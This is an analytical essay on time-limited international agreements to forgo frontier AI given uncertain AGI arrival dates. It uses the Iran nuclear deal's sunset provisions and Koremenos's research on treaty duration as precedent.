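# Sunset clauses in agreements to forgo frontier AI when the arrival date of AGI is uncertain

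## What a time-limited promise to forgo frontier AI involves

A sunset clause ends a limit on a date fixed when the parties make their agreement. The term is how long the limit binds. Arms-control treaties have contained such clauses for decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran attached expiry dates to many of its limits on enriching uranium. A sunset clause could also end a promise to stay out of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Under most proposals to limit AI development, the limits would end in some way, because a broad restriction also forgoes the technology's benefits, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) points out.

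An end date for the promise is hard to choose because nobody knows when the event that matters most to the bargain, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), will happen. AGI is AI that matches human experts across most intellectual work. Forecasters define it differently and disagree by decades about its arrival date, meaning when somebody would first build it. It makes more sense to treat that date as a probability distribution than as a single year.

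A government might sign an agreement in January 2027 promising not to train frontier AI for ten years. In return, it would get security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) suggest both as ways to draw states into an agreement.

The value of a ten-year promise to each side depends on when AGI arrives, which nobody knows at the signing. If AGI arrives in another country in year 4, the promise binds the government for six more years, probably the years in which having the technology matters most. The government has lost its chance of being first or a close second, and the freedom it regains in 2037 may be worth little. If AGI arrives in year 12, the promise expired two years earlier. The government has lost a decade of practice and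 had two years to make up some of it, while the states that compensated it for its restraint got none when restraint mattered most. If AGI never arrives, the government has given up only the ordinary commercial and military value of good AI systems, and the benefits it received may well have been worth more.

The size of the sacrifice also depends on where the negotiators set the limit. A promise to stay some distance behind the frontier would let the state train systems in 2032 that it could not train in 2027, because the frontier will have advanced. The limit could instead be a fixed ceiling on compute, the computing power that goes into training and running AI systems. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps of a computation) and monitor runs above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴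 FLOP. Even under a fixed ceiling, the state could lawfully build stronger models each year, because developers keep finding better algorithms and better data. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research.

### Expiry, withdrawal and conditions

A time-limited promise lapses without anyone deciding to end it, and everyone knows the date in advance, including the companies that want to resume work. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 between the United States and the Soviet Union had a 15-year term with the option of a five-year extension. Its later successor, New START, had a ten-year term. The United States and Russia extended it by five years just before it ran out, Russia then suspended its participation, and the treaty has since expired.

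A withdrawal clause lets a party leave at a time of its choosing, after giving notice. The 1991 treaty also had one, which let a party leave on six months' notice if it judged that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. Such withdrawals can be disputed. North Korea gave notice under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, took it back before the period ended, and left in 2003, but many other members still do not recognise that it has left. For an agreement on AI, Finke recommends four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a large data centre so far took around four months, and members would need to be free in time to stay ahead of an outside state that began building one. A longer notice period would help the remaining parties by giving them more time to react.

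A relaxation condition replaces the date with a stated test that must be met before the parties loosen the limits. Finke imagines a cap on training compute that rises in steps as the parties meet successive tests, and uses "termination condition" for a test that ends the agreement altogether. The test might be a consensus among experts that methods of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) work. The parties then can't know the end date in advance, and someone has to judge whether the test has been passed. Finke rates a fixed time limit high on verifiability but low on accuracy, meaning whether the limit ends when the risk has fallen. Conditions tied to progress in safety rate high on accuracy, medium on verifiability and low on precedent. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey contains criteria for declaring its purpose achieved and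 voiding the whole treaty.

One agreement can combine all of these, and the 1991 treaty combined a date with a right to leave. It matters which of them a critic objects to, because an objection to the end date is often an objection to any exit, and removing the date does not address that objection if the withdrawal clause remains.

### One state or all the leaders

In a one-sided renunciation, such as the ten-year promise above, a state gives up frontier AI while at least one other state goes on developing it. The arrival date then depends mostly on other states' work, and AGI may arrive elsewhere during the term. Even the leading state would delay AGI only a little by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause, and Finke puts the American lead at around seven months. The end date limits the renouncing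 state's exposure, because a shorter term makes it less likely that AGI will arrive while the state is still bound by its promise.

In a mutual halt, the leading states all stop advancing frontier AI for the term, which delays AGI. If AGI would otherwise arrive in year 4, after four years of unrestricted work, a perfect ten-year halt would delay it to year 14, because those four years of work would begin only when the halt expired. In practice, some progress continues during a halt. Finke notes that a cap on training compute alone would not pause development, because data and algorithms go on improving. If progress continued at a quarter of its normal pace, two and a half of the four years of work would be done during the ten-year halt, and AGI would arrive eighteen months after the limits lapsed. At two-fifths of the normal pace, it would arrive just as they lapsed.

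An end date lets a party that renounced frontier AI alone rejoin a race that continued without it, whereas the end of a joint halt restarts the race for every party at once, on a day they all know in advance. One arrangement can also turn into the other. Scher and colleagues expect that a halt by the United States and China without global enforcement would hold only until the next closest actor caught up, likely in a couple of years. From then on, the two powers would be renouncing frontier AI while somebody else built it. Scher and colleagues want a halt that covers every country and could last decades.

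### How far apart the forecasts are

Three published forecasts mark out the range. The AI Futures Project is the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario; its newest forecast, of 10 November, comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, summarises the panel's definition and result. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, some 1,800 people have answered the question posed by Anthony (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*

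| Forecast | What it dates | Newest figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, September 2026 | One publicly announced system that passes a set of tests | Median February 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May 2026 | AI that outdoes top-10% experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050 |

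The tests on Metaculus include a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges question the system by text, image and sound and try to tell it from a person. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* uses the same criteria as Metaculus.

The AI Futures Project has shortened its AI timelines throughout the year. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's August update brought the forecasts slightly earlier. As of November, all the group's authors think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027. This is an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than stop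 using it. Eli Lifland's median for that milestone had previously been about 2030.

A report by METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, influenced Lifland and colleagues most. METR spent eleven weeks with internal data at the AI company Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR found that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounts for some 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, so outsiders must largely take that figure on trust. Lifland and colleagues also warn that they published in haste and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the conclusion.

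The median forecast on Metaculus has barely moved. It was June 2033 in late October 2025 and September 2032 in March 2026, according to a copy kept by the Longterm Wiki. The only source for the latest value, February 2033 by 4 September 2026, is a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, which is weak evidence. Both that value and the institute's survey, which closed on 11 May, predate the METR report. The range within a single forecast is also wide. The one shown beside the October 2025 median ran from October 2028 to June 2045.

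The gap between 2027 and 2050 comes mainly from disagreement about the pace of progress, not from differing definitions. The AI Futures Project gives the earliest date but sets the highest bar, AI that beats the best experts at nearly everything, although only the institute's panel adds a limit on cost. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks in real work than the fast forecasts project, and that this shortfall grew between June and October. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most and that experts had also been too slow. That record is short, but it is a reason to move the panel's 2050 date somewhat earlier. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz,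 writing as thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, accepts the direction of the November update and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

For anyone drafting an agreement, the conditions behind a forecast matter at least as much as its date. In August the AI Futures Project stated explicitly that its forecasts assume development as fast as is technically feasible. Such forecasts suit a one-sided promise, where other states keep racing, but they cannot supply the arrival date under a mutual halt, which is meant to prevent development at that speed. The Metaculus question does not assume this pace, so its median already includes whatever chance the forecasters give to a pause, perhaps including one under the treaty being negotiated. It also counts only publicly announced systems, so it would miss an unannounced one, which a state bound by a promise has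 good reason to worry about.

### Waiting and breaking out

According to these forecasts, AGI could arrive anywhere from the first year of the ten-year promise to long after it has lapsed. The other parties therefore have two worries about what the state will do, given that it knows when its promise ends.

One possibility is that the state will simply wait, keeping every rule and collecting the benefits while treating the promise as a postponement. In a one-sided renunciation, waiting is risky because AGI may arrive elsewhere before the term ends. The risk is smaller in a mutual halt, and every party can wait at the same time.

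The other worry is that the state will use the term to prepare a breakout, a rapid move, secret or open, to the forbidden capability. In Iran's case, the standard measure was breakout time, which is how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous capabilities, so AI has no obvious equivalent of "enough for one bomb". That makes it hard to estimate the response window, the time the other parties have to respond to a breakout before it succeeds.

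Preparation need not break the agreement either. Finke observes that if AI developers are confident that nobody will renew the limits, they can spend the time before expiry preparing for a larger effort. The parties might then have to extend the limits to cover these preparations, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. A state that hires engineers and builds data centres in year 9 may plan to wait for the limits to expire or to break them early, and outside observers would struggle to tell which until it started a forbidden training run.

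## The Iran nuclear deal's expiry dates and the dispute over them

The closest precedent for a time-limited promise to stop short of a dangerous technology is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran agreed to in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and unusually close inspection, and in return the other parties agreed to lift the sanctions they had imposed over it. Most of the limits had end dates, which became one of the main objections to the deal in the United States and Israel.

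The central issue was enrichment. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope used in both reactors and bombs. The deal allowed Iran to enrich to 3.67%, a level suited to reactor fuel, whereas a bomb needs about 90%, according to *Parsing the Iran Deal* (2015) by Perkovich, Hibbs and colleagues. The same centrifuges can produce both reactor fuel and bomb material, so a country that builds an enrichment plant for its power stations also moves closer to a weapon.

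### The timetable

The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) between Iran and the E3/EU+3 (the six powers and the European Union) sets out the limits. For ten years, Iran would enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type, the IR-1. It had about 19,000 centrifuges at the time. For fifteen years, it would enrich to no more than 3.67% and keep at most 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, down from about 10,000 kg of enriched uranium.

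The deal's time limits were counted from two different dates. For the nuclear limits, the count began on 16 January 2016, when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, verified that Iran had made the required cuts. For the UN's own measures, it began on 18 October 2015.

| Duration | Due to end | What would lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | October 2023 to July 2024 | UN restrictions on missile technology; the tightest limits on developing advanced centrifuges |
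| 10 years | October 2025 and January 2026 | The UN resolution behind the deal, with its mechanism for restoring sanctions; the cap of 5,060 centrifuges |
| 15 years | January 2031 | The 3.67% ceiling and the 300 kg stockpile limit; the bans on enriching at the underground Fordow site and on extracting plutonium from spent fuel |
| 20 years | January 2036 | Surveillance of centrifuge rotors and bellows |
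| 25 years | January 2041 | Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate |
| Permanent | No date | The pledge never to seek nuclear weapons; the ban on work that could contribute to a nuclear explosive; the duty to ship the Arak reactor's spent fuel abroad |

Even the individual steps were gradual. At the end of year 8, Iran could start making its two most advanced centrifuges, the IR-6 and the IR-8, at up to 200 of each a year, but without rotors, the parts that spin. Six months later, it could test up to 30 of each. After year 10, it could make up to 200 complete machines of each type a year and would store them under IAEA monitoring until its programme needed them.

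The limits were staggered partly for political reasons. The E3/EU+3 and Iran described them in the preface as a first stage, followed by a "gradual evolution, at a reasonable pace" towards a commercial nuclear programme. The six powers would gain confidence in Iran's intentions over time, and Iran would eventually be treated like any other state without nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Perkovich and colleagues explain that the other parties staggered their concessions too, lifting some sanctions at the outset and the rest after eight and ten years, which preserved their leverage.

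The other reason was technical. Breakout time depends on the centrifuges' annual enrichment capacity and on the size and enrichment level of the uranium stockpile. If every limit had lapsed on one day, breakout time would have fallen sharply. Negotiators expected a slower decline because the stockpile limit lasted five years longer than the cap on centrifuges, a diplomat told the Associated Press, according to JTA's *Secret add-on to Iran deal reportedly allows stepped-up nukes production by 2027*. The monitoring of rotors and uranium ore lasted longest, which makes sense if the worry is a hidden plant, since it would need both.

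### How breakout time was meant to change

American officials estimated that Iran's breakout time before the deal was two to three months, and the negotiators chose the limits to raise it to at least twelve months for a decade. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that follows Iran's programme, disputed the twelve-month figure because Iran would keep about 1,000 better centrifuges, of the IR-2m type, in monitored storage. The institute thought Iran would probably reinstall them during a breakout, which would cut the time to seven months.

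President Obama himself made the decline after the first decade public in April 2015, when the parties had agreed only on a framework. He told the American broadcaster NPR that a "more relevant fear" concerned years 13, 14 and 15, when Iran would have advanced centrifuges and "the breakout times would have shrunk almost down to zero", according to Iran Watch's transcript, *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework* (2015).

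State Department spokeswoman Marie Harf then said Obama had been describing a scenario without a deal (The Times of Israel, *Washington walks back ‘near-zero’ Iran breakout time comment*). The transcript barely supports that reading. Moments after the remark, Obama said the deal provided 13 to 15 years of assurance and conceded that breakout times in years 13 and 14 might be much shorter. In August, he said more mildly that after 15 years Iran might again be a few months from a bomb, as it already was, and asked, "why is that a bad deal?" (quoted in TheBlaze, *Obama*, 2015).

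The public text contained few details about what would happen after year 10. Those were in a confidential enrichment plan that Iran had negotiated with the six powers and submitted to the IAEA, and that the Associated Press obtained for *AP Exclusive* (2016). Starting in January 2027, Iran would replace its old centrifuges with 2,500 to 3,500 advanced ones, which would be fewer but up to five times as efficient. Its enrichment rate would more than double, and the Associated Press calculated that breakout time would fall to six months or less. A State Department spokesman denied that breakout time would be halved by year 11. Ernest Moniz, the energy secretary, replied that the administration had promised a one-year breakout time only for the first ten years. He also confirmed that Iran could install as many advanced centrifuges as it liked after year 13.

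The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) gave a fuller calculation. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). An IR-1 centrifuge does about 0.9 to 1 SWU a year, so 5,060 of them do 4,500 to 5,060. By the end of year 13, the plan would give Iran about 12,500 SWU a year from its mid-range machines, 975 from a cascade (a linked group) of 150 IR-6 centrifuges, and 1,092 from a cascade of 84 IR-8s. The total of 14,567 SWU is roughly three times the earlier capacity. Dividing the earlier breakout time of twelve months by three gives four months.

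The institute called this estimate preliminary and acknowledged that simple division may understate breakout times. Some of the machines were also unproven, as the IR-4 had not worked well and the IR-8 had not yet enriched any uranium. But after year 13, Iran intended to build a capacity of 100,000 SWU per year. By the same crude method, that would cut breakout time to under three weeks, close to what Obama had said.

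The plan also covered Iran's preparations for the next stage. From the end of year 8, Iran would expand its capacity to make centrifuges, two years before it could use them to produce more enriched uranium. Since Iran had declared these preparations in advance, inspectors could compare them with what it actually built. This would help them notice if the work ran ahead of schedule, though it would not reveal why Iran wanted the extra capacity. The institute was less reassured, because Iran called the plan a voluntary commitment and it was unclear what the other parties could do if Iran sped it up.

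### The argument about the end dates

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, attacked the end dates before the deal was complete. He told the US Congress on 3 March 2015 that the emerging terms would leave Iran with a vast nuclear programme and lift the restrictions on it in about a decade. Such a deal, he said, "paves Iran's path to the bomb" (The Jerusalem Post, *Netanyahu to Congress*). The following month, the Speaker of the House, John Boehner, and other Republicans cited Obama's remark about near-zero breakout time as a sign of the plan's weakness (BTPM, 2015). When President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal, he also called the sunset provisions unacceptable.

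Critics argue that the expiry dates are dangerous even if Iran never cheats. After fifteen years of full compliance, Iran would have better centrifuges than it started with, some of them tested under the deal, and its economy would have had years to recover from sanctions. It could then legally build an industrial enrichment plant. The other powers would have no violation to act on until Iran moved to make a bomb, when they might have only weeks to respond.

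Perkovich and colleagues, who set out to analyse the deal impartially, accepted much of this. They noted that once the restrictions ended, Iran could expand enrichment without limits on technology, level or location, and that nobody had settled how to judge whether its pace was "reasonable". Sanctions relief might also weaken enforcement while the restrictions lasted, because foreign companies would have business in Iran to protect.

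The Institute for Science and International Security found that the plan gave Iran another incentive to improve its centrifuges. The plan allowed fewer centrifuges as the output of each one rose, but the limit stayed at 2,500 for all machines of 5 SWU or more. If Iran raised the output of each machine from 5 to 6 SWU, it could lawfully produce 15,000 SWU a year instead of 12,500. The institute expected tension to rise as the limits loosened, possibly from year 9, and its head, David Albright, warned that the plan could lead to war. If he was right, an end date can cause trouble well before it arrives, because rivals respond to what they expect to happen afterwards.

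Defenders of the deal replied that its most important promises had no end date. NTI's *Iran Deal Never Expires*, a chart from an American non-profit group, lists these promises, beginning with the pledge never to seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The NPT also bans Iran from having them, but Perkovich and colleagues argued that the deal strengthened the treaty. A state can leave the NPT and then, in principle, seek a bomb, whereas Iran had now promised never to seek one under any circumstances. The deal also banned specific kinds of weapons research that the NPT does not mention.

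The claim of permanence was somewhat overstated. The chart lists inspection of any site within 24 days as a permanent duty, but the E3/EU+3 and Iran agreed to the procedure for resolving access disputes for only 15 years. The broader inspection rights came from the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more access to undeclared sites. Iran had to apply it provisionally and, after eight years, seek ratification, but had no explicit duty ever to bring it into force. A permanent ban on weapons makes racing to build a bomb illegal, which helps other states justify a response, but it does not lengthen breakout time and so gives them no more time to respond.

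The defenders' better argument was that the deal gained time. Obama said that without it, Iran's breakout time would immediately be two to three months, and there would be little insight into the programme. With it, for over a decade, the United States would have more than a year to respond. By year 13, it would know far more about Iran's programme, and a future president would have all the options that Obama had. He thought this worthwhile even if Iran's government never changed. He also said that Netanyahu had offered no "viable alternative", according to The Iran Primer, a reference site on Iran.

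The disagreement was therefore about what would have happened without the deal. Netanyahu believed that more pressure would produce better terms, which would have made ten to fifteen years of limits a poor bargain. If he was wrong, the deal was a good one, since the realistic alternative was no limits at all. Events since 2018 support Obama on this point. The United States went back to sanctions, and Iran expanded its programme without accepting stricter terms. This is the best evidence available, but it is imperfect because Iran was reacting to an American withdrawal and the other powers did not join in the pressure.

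Obama's claim that a future president's options would be "undiminished" looks weaker now. Tabaar (2025) reports in *An Obituary for the JCPOA* that political allies of Hassan Rouhani, Iran's president when the deal was made, now argue that it gave Iran ten years to strengthen its missiles and drones. They have a motive to exaggerate because they are defending their own record, but both sides can use the time that a temporary agreement provides.

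### The collapse

According to *Iran's Nuclear Program*, a Congressional Research Service report, the IAEA and the other participating governments indicated until July 2019 that Iran was meeting its obligations. By then the United States had been out of the deal for more than a year and was reimposing sanctions. Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, justified Iran's breaches by citing paragraph 26 of the deal, which recorded Iran's position that renewed sanctions would entitle it to stop performing its commitments in whole or in part.

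Iran went on to exceed the deal's limits on its stockpile, enrichment level and number of centrifuges. In February 2021, it ended the extra monitoring that the deal required, and in June 2022 the IAEA removed its surveillance equipment at Iran's request. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025. By that October, Iran reportedly held around 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Tabaar. The United States and Israel attacked the country again from 28 February 2026, and the IAEA has since stopped almost all its inspection work there.

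The UN's embargo on conventional arms expired on schedule in October 2020, as did its missile restrictions in October 2023, according to The Iran Primer's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal*. We can infer little from these expirations about how Iran would have behaved once its nuclear limits lapsed, since it had long ignored the missile restrictions. The European Union also departed from the schedule, keeping its remaining nuclear sanctions in place in October 2023, when it was due to lift them.

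### Snapback and its own expiry date

The deal included a way to restore UN sanctions, known as snapback. Normally, any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto new sanctions, and Russia or China could have protected Iran in this way. The drafters of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* avoided that by reversing the question put to the vote:

1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
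2. The Council votes within 30 days on a resolution to *continue* the relief from sanctions. If nobody has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. Unless that resolution passes, the old sanctions return automatically after the thirtieth day.

France, the United Kingdom or the United States could therefore use its veto to end the sanctions relief on its own, if it was still a participant in the deal. No country could use a veto to keep the relief in place.

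That condition mattered in August 2020, when the United States tried to trigger snapback two years after leaving the deal. The remaining parties and the Council's president argued that the United States had given up the right to do so, and the UN Secretary-General declined to act on its claim that the sanctions were back in force.

Snapback was also due to end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, when all the resolution's provisions would terminate under paragraph 8. After that, restoring sanctions would require an ordinary resolution, which Russia or China could veto. Paragraph 9 cancelled the termination if snapback was used first. France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) therefore had to use snapback before the deadline or lose it. The procedure took 30 days, so they had to begin by about mid-September.

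France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* reports that a resolution to continue sanctions relief failed on 19 September. A proposal by China and Russia to postpone the deadline to 18 April 2026, with a possible further extension, failed on 26 September. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

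The E3 formally complained about Iran's breaches in January 2020 but did not use snapback for more than five years. The approaching expiry then left them weeks to decide, in the aftermath of a war. They might well have kept waiting if snapback had been permanent. It is hard to know whether the deadline did harm, because that depends on whether more time for diplomacy would have achieved anything.

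Snapback's expiry date was an odd choice in any case, because it fell more than five years before the 3.67% ceiling and the stockpile limit were due to end. Even if every party had honoured the deal, those limits would have lost their strongest means of enforcement with a third of their term left. In 2016, the Institute for Science and International Security had suggested that the Council extend the resolution for another ten years.

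On 18 October 2025, China, Iran and Russia wrote to the Council that the resolution had ended on schedule. They argued that the E3 had no standing to trigger snapback because it had "ceased to perform" its own commitments, and that it had not exhausted the deal's procedure for settling disputes. On the opposing view, snapback extended the UN sanctions indefinitely, so a measure with a ten-year term now has no end date. Although the resolution's end date had been set ten years in advance, the Congressional Research Service notes that Council members were still arguing in September 2026 about whether it had expired.

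### What the precedent can show

The deal's history does not show whether Iran would have waited for its limits to expire, rushed to build a bomb in year 14, or lost interest. The United States left after less than two and a half years, and Iran complied for about three and a half. The cap on centrifuges was not due to lapse until January 2026, and the enrichment ceiling not until 2031.

The enrichment plan is evidence that Iran meant to expand enrichment once it lawfully could, but expanding enrichment is not the same as building a bomb. The Institute for Science and International Security, a stern critic, thought Iran might delay or drop the plan because buying enriched uranium abroad made more economic sense. Iran's breaches after 2019 don't settle the matter either, because they came after the United States reimposed sanctions.

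The precedent is more informative about politics. It shows that a state under heavy pressure may accept limits with end dates and keep to them for years, but that those dates can reduce support for the agreement among the states offering the benefits. It is difficult to say how much they reduced it, because American opponents also disliked the sanctions relief and the acceptance of any Iranian enrichment. The United States might also have withdrawn from a deal with permanent limits on the same programme. The end dates probably contributed to the withdrawal without being sufficient to cause it.

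A longer term would not have prevented the withdrawal. If the deal had made Iran's limits permanent, Trump could still have left on the same day, and Iran could have given the same reason for exceeding them. The American debate focused on what Iran might do in year 13, but the deal began to fail in year 3, when the United States left. During the April 2015 interview, NPR's Steve Inskeep asked Obama about Scott Walker, a possible Republican candidate who had promised to revoke the deal on his first day as president. Obama answered that any elected president would know enough about foreign policy not to challenge the executive's agreements in this way.

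Both the agreement and the Security Council's resolution state that the terms set no precedent for any other state. This legal disclaimer doesn't prevent analysts from drawing lessons from the deal, but there are better reasons to be cautious about applying those lessons to AI.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The biggest difference from AI is that enrichment had a known technical end point. Physicists knew that a bomb needs uranium enriched to about 90%, roughly how much of it, and how much separative work that takes. The negotiators could therefore set a target breakout time of one year and work out which combinations of centrifuges and stockpiles would meet it. Their critics could use the same units to calculate the breakout time in year 13. The two sides' estimates differed modestly, at four months and six.

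Nobody can do that calculation for AGI, because the scale at which training becomes dangerous is unknown. A government could not choose a term or a ceiling that would guarantee a particular response window, or tell how fast the window would shrink after the limits lapsed. The Iran deal's end dates were controversial even though everybody could estimate their consequences. The parties to an AI agreement would have to accept an end date without such an estimate.

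The arrival date was not uncertain for Iran either, because nuclear weapons had existed for seventy years and five of the six powers negotiating with it already had them. No discovery by another country during the deal's term could suddenly have made Iran's restraint a much greater disadvantage, but a state that renounces frontier AI alone takes that risk. The deal also imposed no nuclear limits on the six powers, so it is a precedent for one-sided renunciation but offers little guidance on a mutual halt.

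Inspectors could seal centrifuges in storage, watch a rotor workshop and follow uranium from the mine. When the enrichment plan allowed for better centrifuges, it adjusted the permitted number by their measured output, which was possible because the parties agreed on how to measure it. Compute is also physical and can be counted in a similar way, but improvements in algorithms and data cannot, and there is no agreed unit for how much closer they bring a state to AGI. The E3/EU+3 and Iran left computer-based design work almost unrestricted. Iran could go on designing new centrifuges by computer simulation, including at universities, and needed approval only to build a prototype for mechanical testing. That gap was tolerable because a simulated centrifuge enriches no uranium, whereas AI research done on a computer can itself improve the forbidden product.

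Finally, the most reassuring part of the defenders' reply would not apply to an AI agreement. When Iran's limits lapsed, the NPT's ban on nuclear weapons would have remained, along with an inspection agreement of indefinite duration. No comparable treaty bans AGI, so when a promise to forgo frontier AI expires, the state is free to build it unless the parties have agreed on a permanent replacement. Snapback worked quickly because the Security Council could restore sanctions resolutions it had spent years passing, whereas the drafters of an AI agreement would have to negotiate the penalties from scratch.

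## Why states agree to end dates

End dates like those in the Iran deal are common. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist, studied a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), she reports that the typical agreement has a finite term, as do over 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones. Onderco's summary of her work in *Networked Nonproliferation* says that about half of security treaties have a limited term, five years on average. A ten-year promise to forgo frontier AI would be long by that standard.

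Negotiators choose end dates deliberately. If a treaty has no clause on ending or leaving it, international law presumes that it lasts indefinitely and that members have no right to withdraw.

### A finite term as insurance

Two states may both expect to gain from an agreement without knowing how the gains will be divided. Koremenos compares such an agreement to an experience good, the economists' term for something whose value buyers discover only by using it. A state that fears being stuck with a poor share may refuse a permanent deal, even one that would probably benefit it.

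Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) turns this idea into a formal model. Two states first agree to divide the expected gains according to their relative bargaining power. They then choose between a single agreement lasting two periods and two agreements of one period each, with a renegotiation in between. After the first period, they see how the gains were actually divided. If they chose the shorter agreements, they can then realign the division.

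A summary on the blog Monotonous Menagerie (2011) lists the model's assumptions. Both states care about the future and dislike risk. They start with the same beliefs about what they don't know, and when new evidence comes in, they revise those beliefs in the same way. States lose something whenever they negotiate, renegotiate or break an agreement, and writing a contract that covered every possible future would take too many resources.

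For example, suppose an agreement yields ten units of benefit in each of two periods, and the two states intend to split them equally. In practice, one will receive eight and the other two, but neither knows which it will be. Under the long agreement, the unlucky state receives two units in both periods. Under the short ones, it receives two in the first period and, after renegotiation, five in the second. A state's average gain is the same either way, but the short agreements make a very bad result less likely.

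The value of this protection depends on how much a state dislikes risk. Economists often represent risk aversion by valuing a gain at the square root of its size. On that assumption, an equal chance of receiving eight units or two is worth as much as a certain 4.5, so a state would give up as much as half a unit for a renegotiation that guaranteed it five. If the possible shares were nine and one, the gamble would be worth four, and the state would give up as much as one unit.

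The model therefore predicts that states will prefer a limited term when they are more uncertain about how an agreement will divide the gains. It also predicts that a limited term will be less attractive when there is more "noise", meaning variation in outcomes that the agreement did not cause. If a state's exports fall after it signs a trade deal, the cause may be the deal or a bad harvest. When the parties can't tell which, they have learned little that would help them renegotiate, but they must still spend time and resources doing so.

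In a fuller version of the model, time continues indefinitely and the states also choose when to renegotiate. They can start with a finite agreement and move to a permanent one once they have learned enough to accept the permanent risk.

*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) extends the argument to events that nobody controls, such as a change in prices or politics after the signing. It similarly predicts that states will use finite terms more often when the future is more uncertain and when they are more averse to risk, and less often when such terms are more burdensome.

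An end date may even make a promise more credible. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, gives the example of the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which set export quotas to raise and stabilise the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance of the market, while many African producers, whose output was growing fast, did not. The parties probably could not have agreed on permanent quotas, and the African states would have had a growing reason to break them. But all the parties could accept quotas for a limited period, and they changed how the quotas were distributed in 1968, 1976 and 1983. The United States, which joined for Cold War reasons despite its free-market principles, would probably not have accepted a permanent cartel either.

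Koremenos also warns against using a treaty's duration to measure how much it requires of states. The United States has ratified many human rights treaties of indefinite duration that require little change in its behaviour. The coffee agreements arguably required more change while they lasted. An AI treaty might be permanent because it contains only vague principles, while a five-year ban on large training runs would require much more of states.

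### How well the theory fits real treaties

In the 2005 paper, Koremenos tested the predictions on a random sample of agreements from economics, the environment, human rights and security. Random sampling matters because scholars usually study famous treaties, which may be unusual. Koremenos reports that the predictions "strongly survive" the test.

The dataset has since grown to 234 agreements, most of them from 1970 to 1999. One set of coders judged what problems the parties faced, and a separate set recorded each agreement's provisions, so that knowing the provisions couldn't influence how anyone judged the problems. To count an agreement as highly uncertain, a coder had to argue that shocks could substantially change the distribution of gains over time, or that there was great uncertainty about how the agreement would work in practice. About 60% met this standard.

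This is good evidence that end dates follow a pattern, but weaker evidence of why states agree to them. Coders had to judge, decades later, how uncertain a situation had looked to the negotiators. A correlation between uncertainty and finite terms also does not show that the agreements would have failed without end dates.

Copelovitch and Putnam argue in *Design in Context* (2014) that theories of this kind leave out "institutional context", meaning whether the prospective partners already have agreements with each other. If a design has worked for two governments before, it should influence what they write next. Earlier agreements could then explain much of a pattern that Koremenos attributes to the problem an agreement is meant to solve.

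One of Koremenos's own examples fits both explanations. Between 1957 and 1967, the United States and Taiwan made four limited-term agreements on surplus farm commodities, chiefly cotton. She points out that the commodities and quantities changed between agreements, which suggests that the governments were adapting to supply and demand. But they also kept using the same type of agreement, perhaps because it was familiar. Both explanations could be true, since governments may copy a design because it let them adapt.

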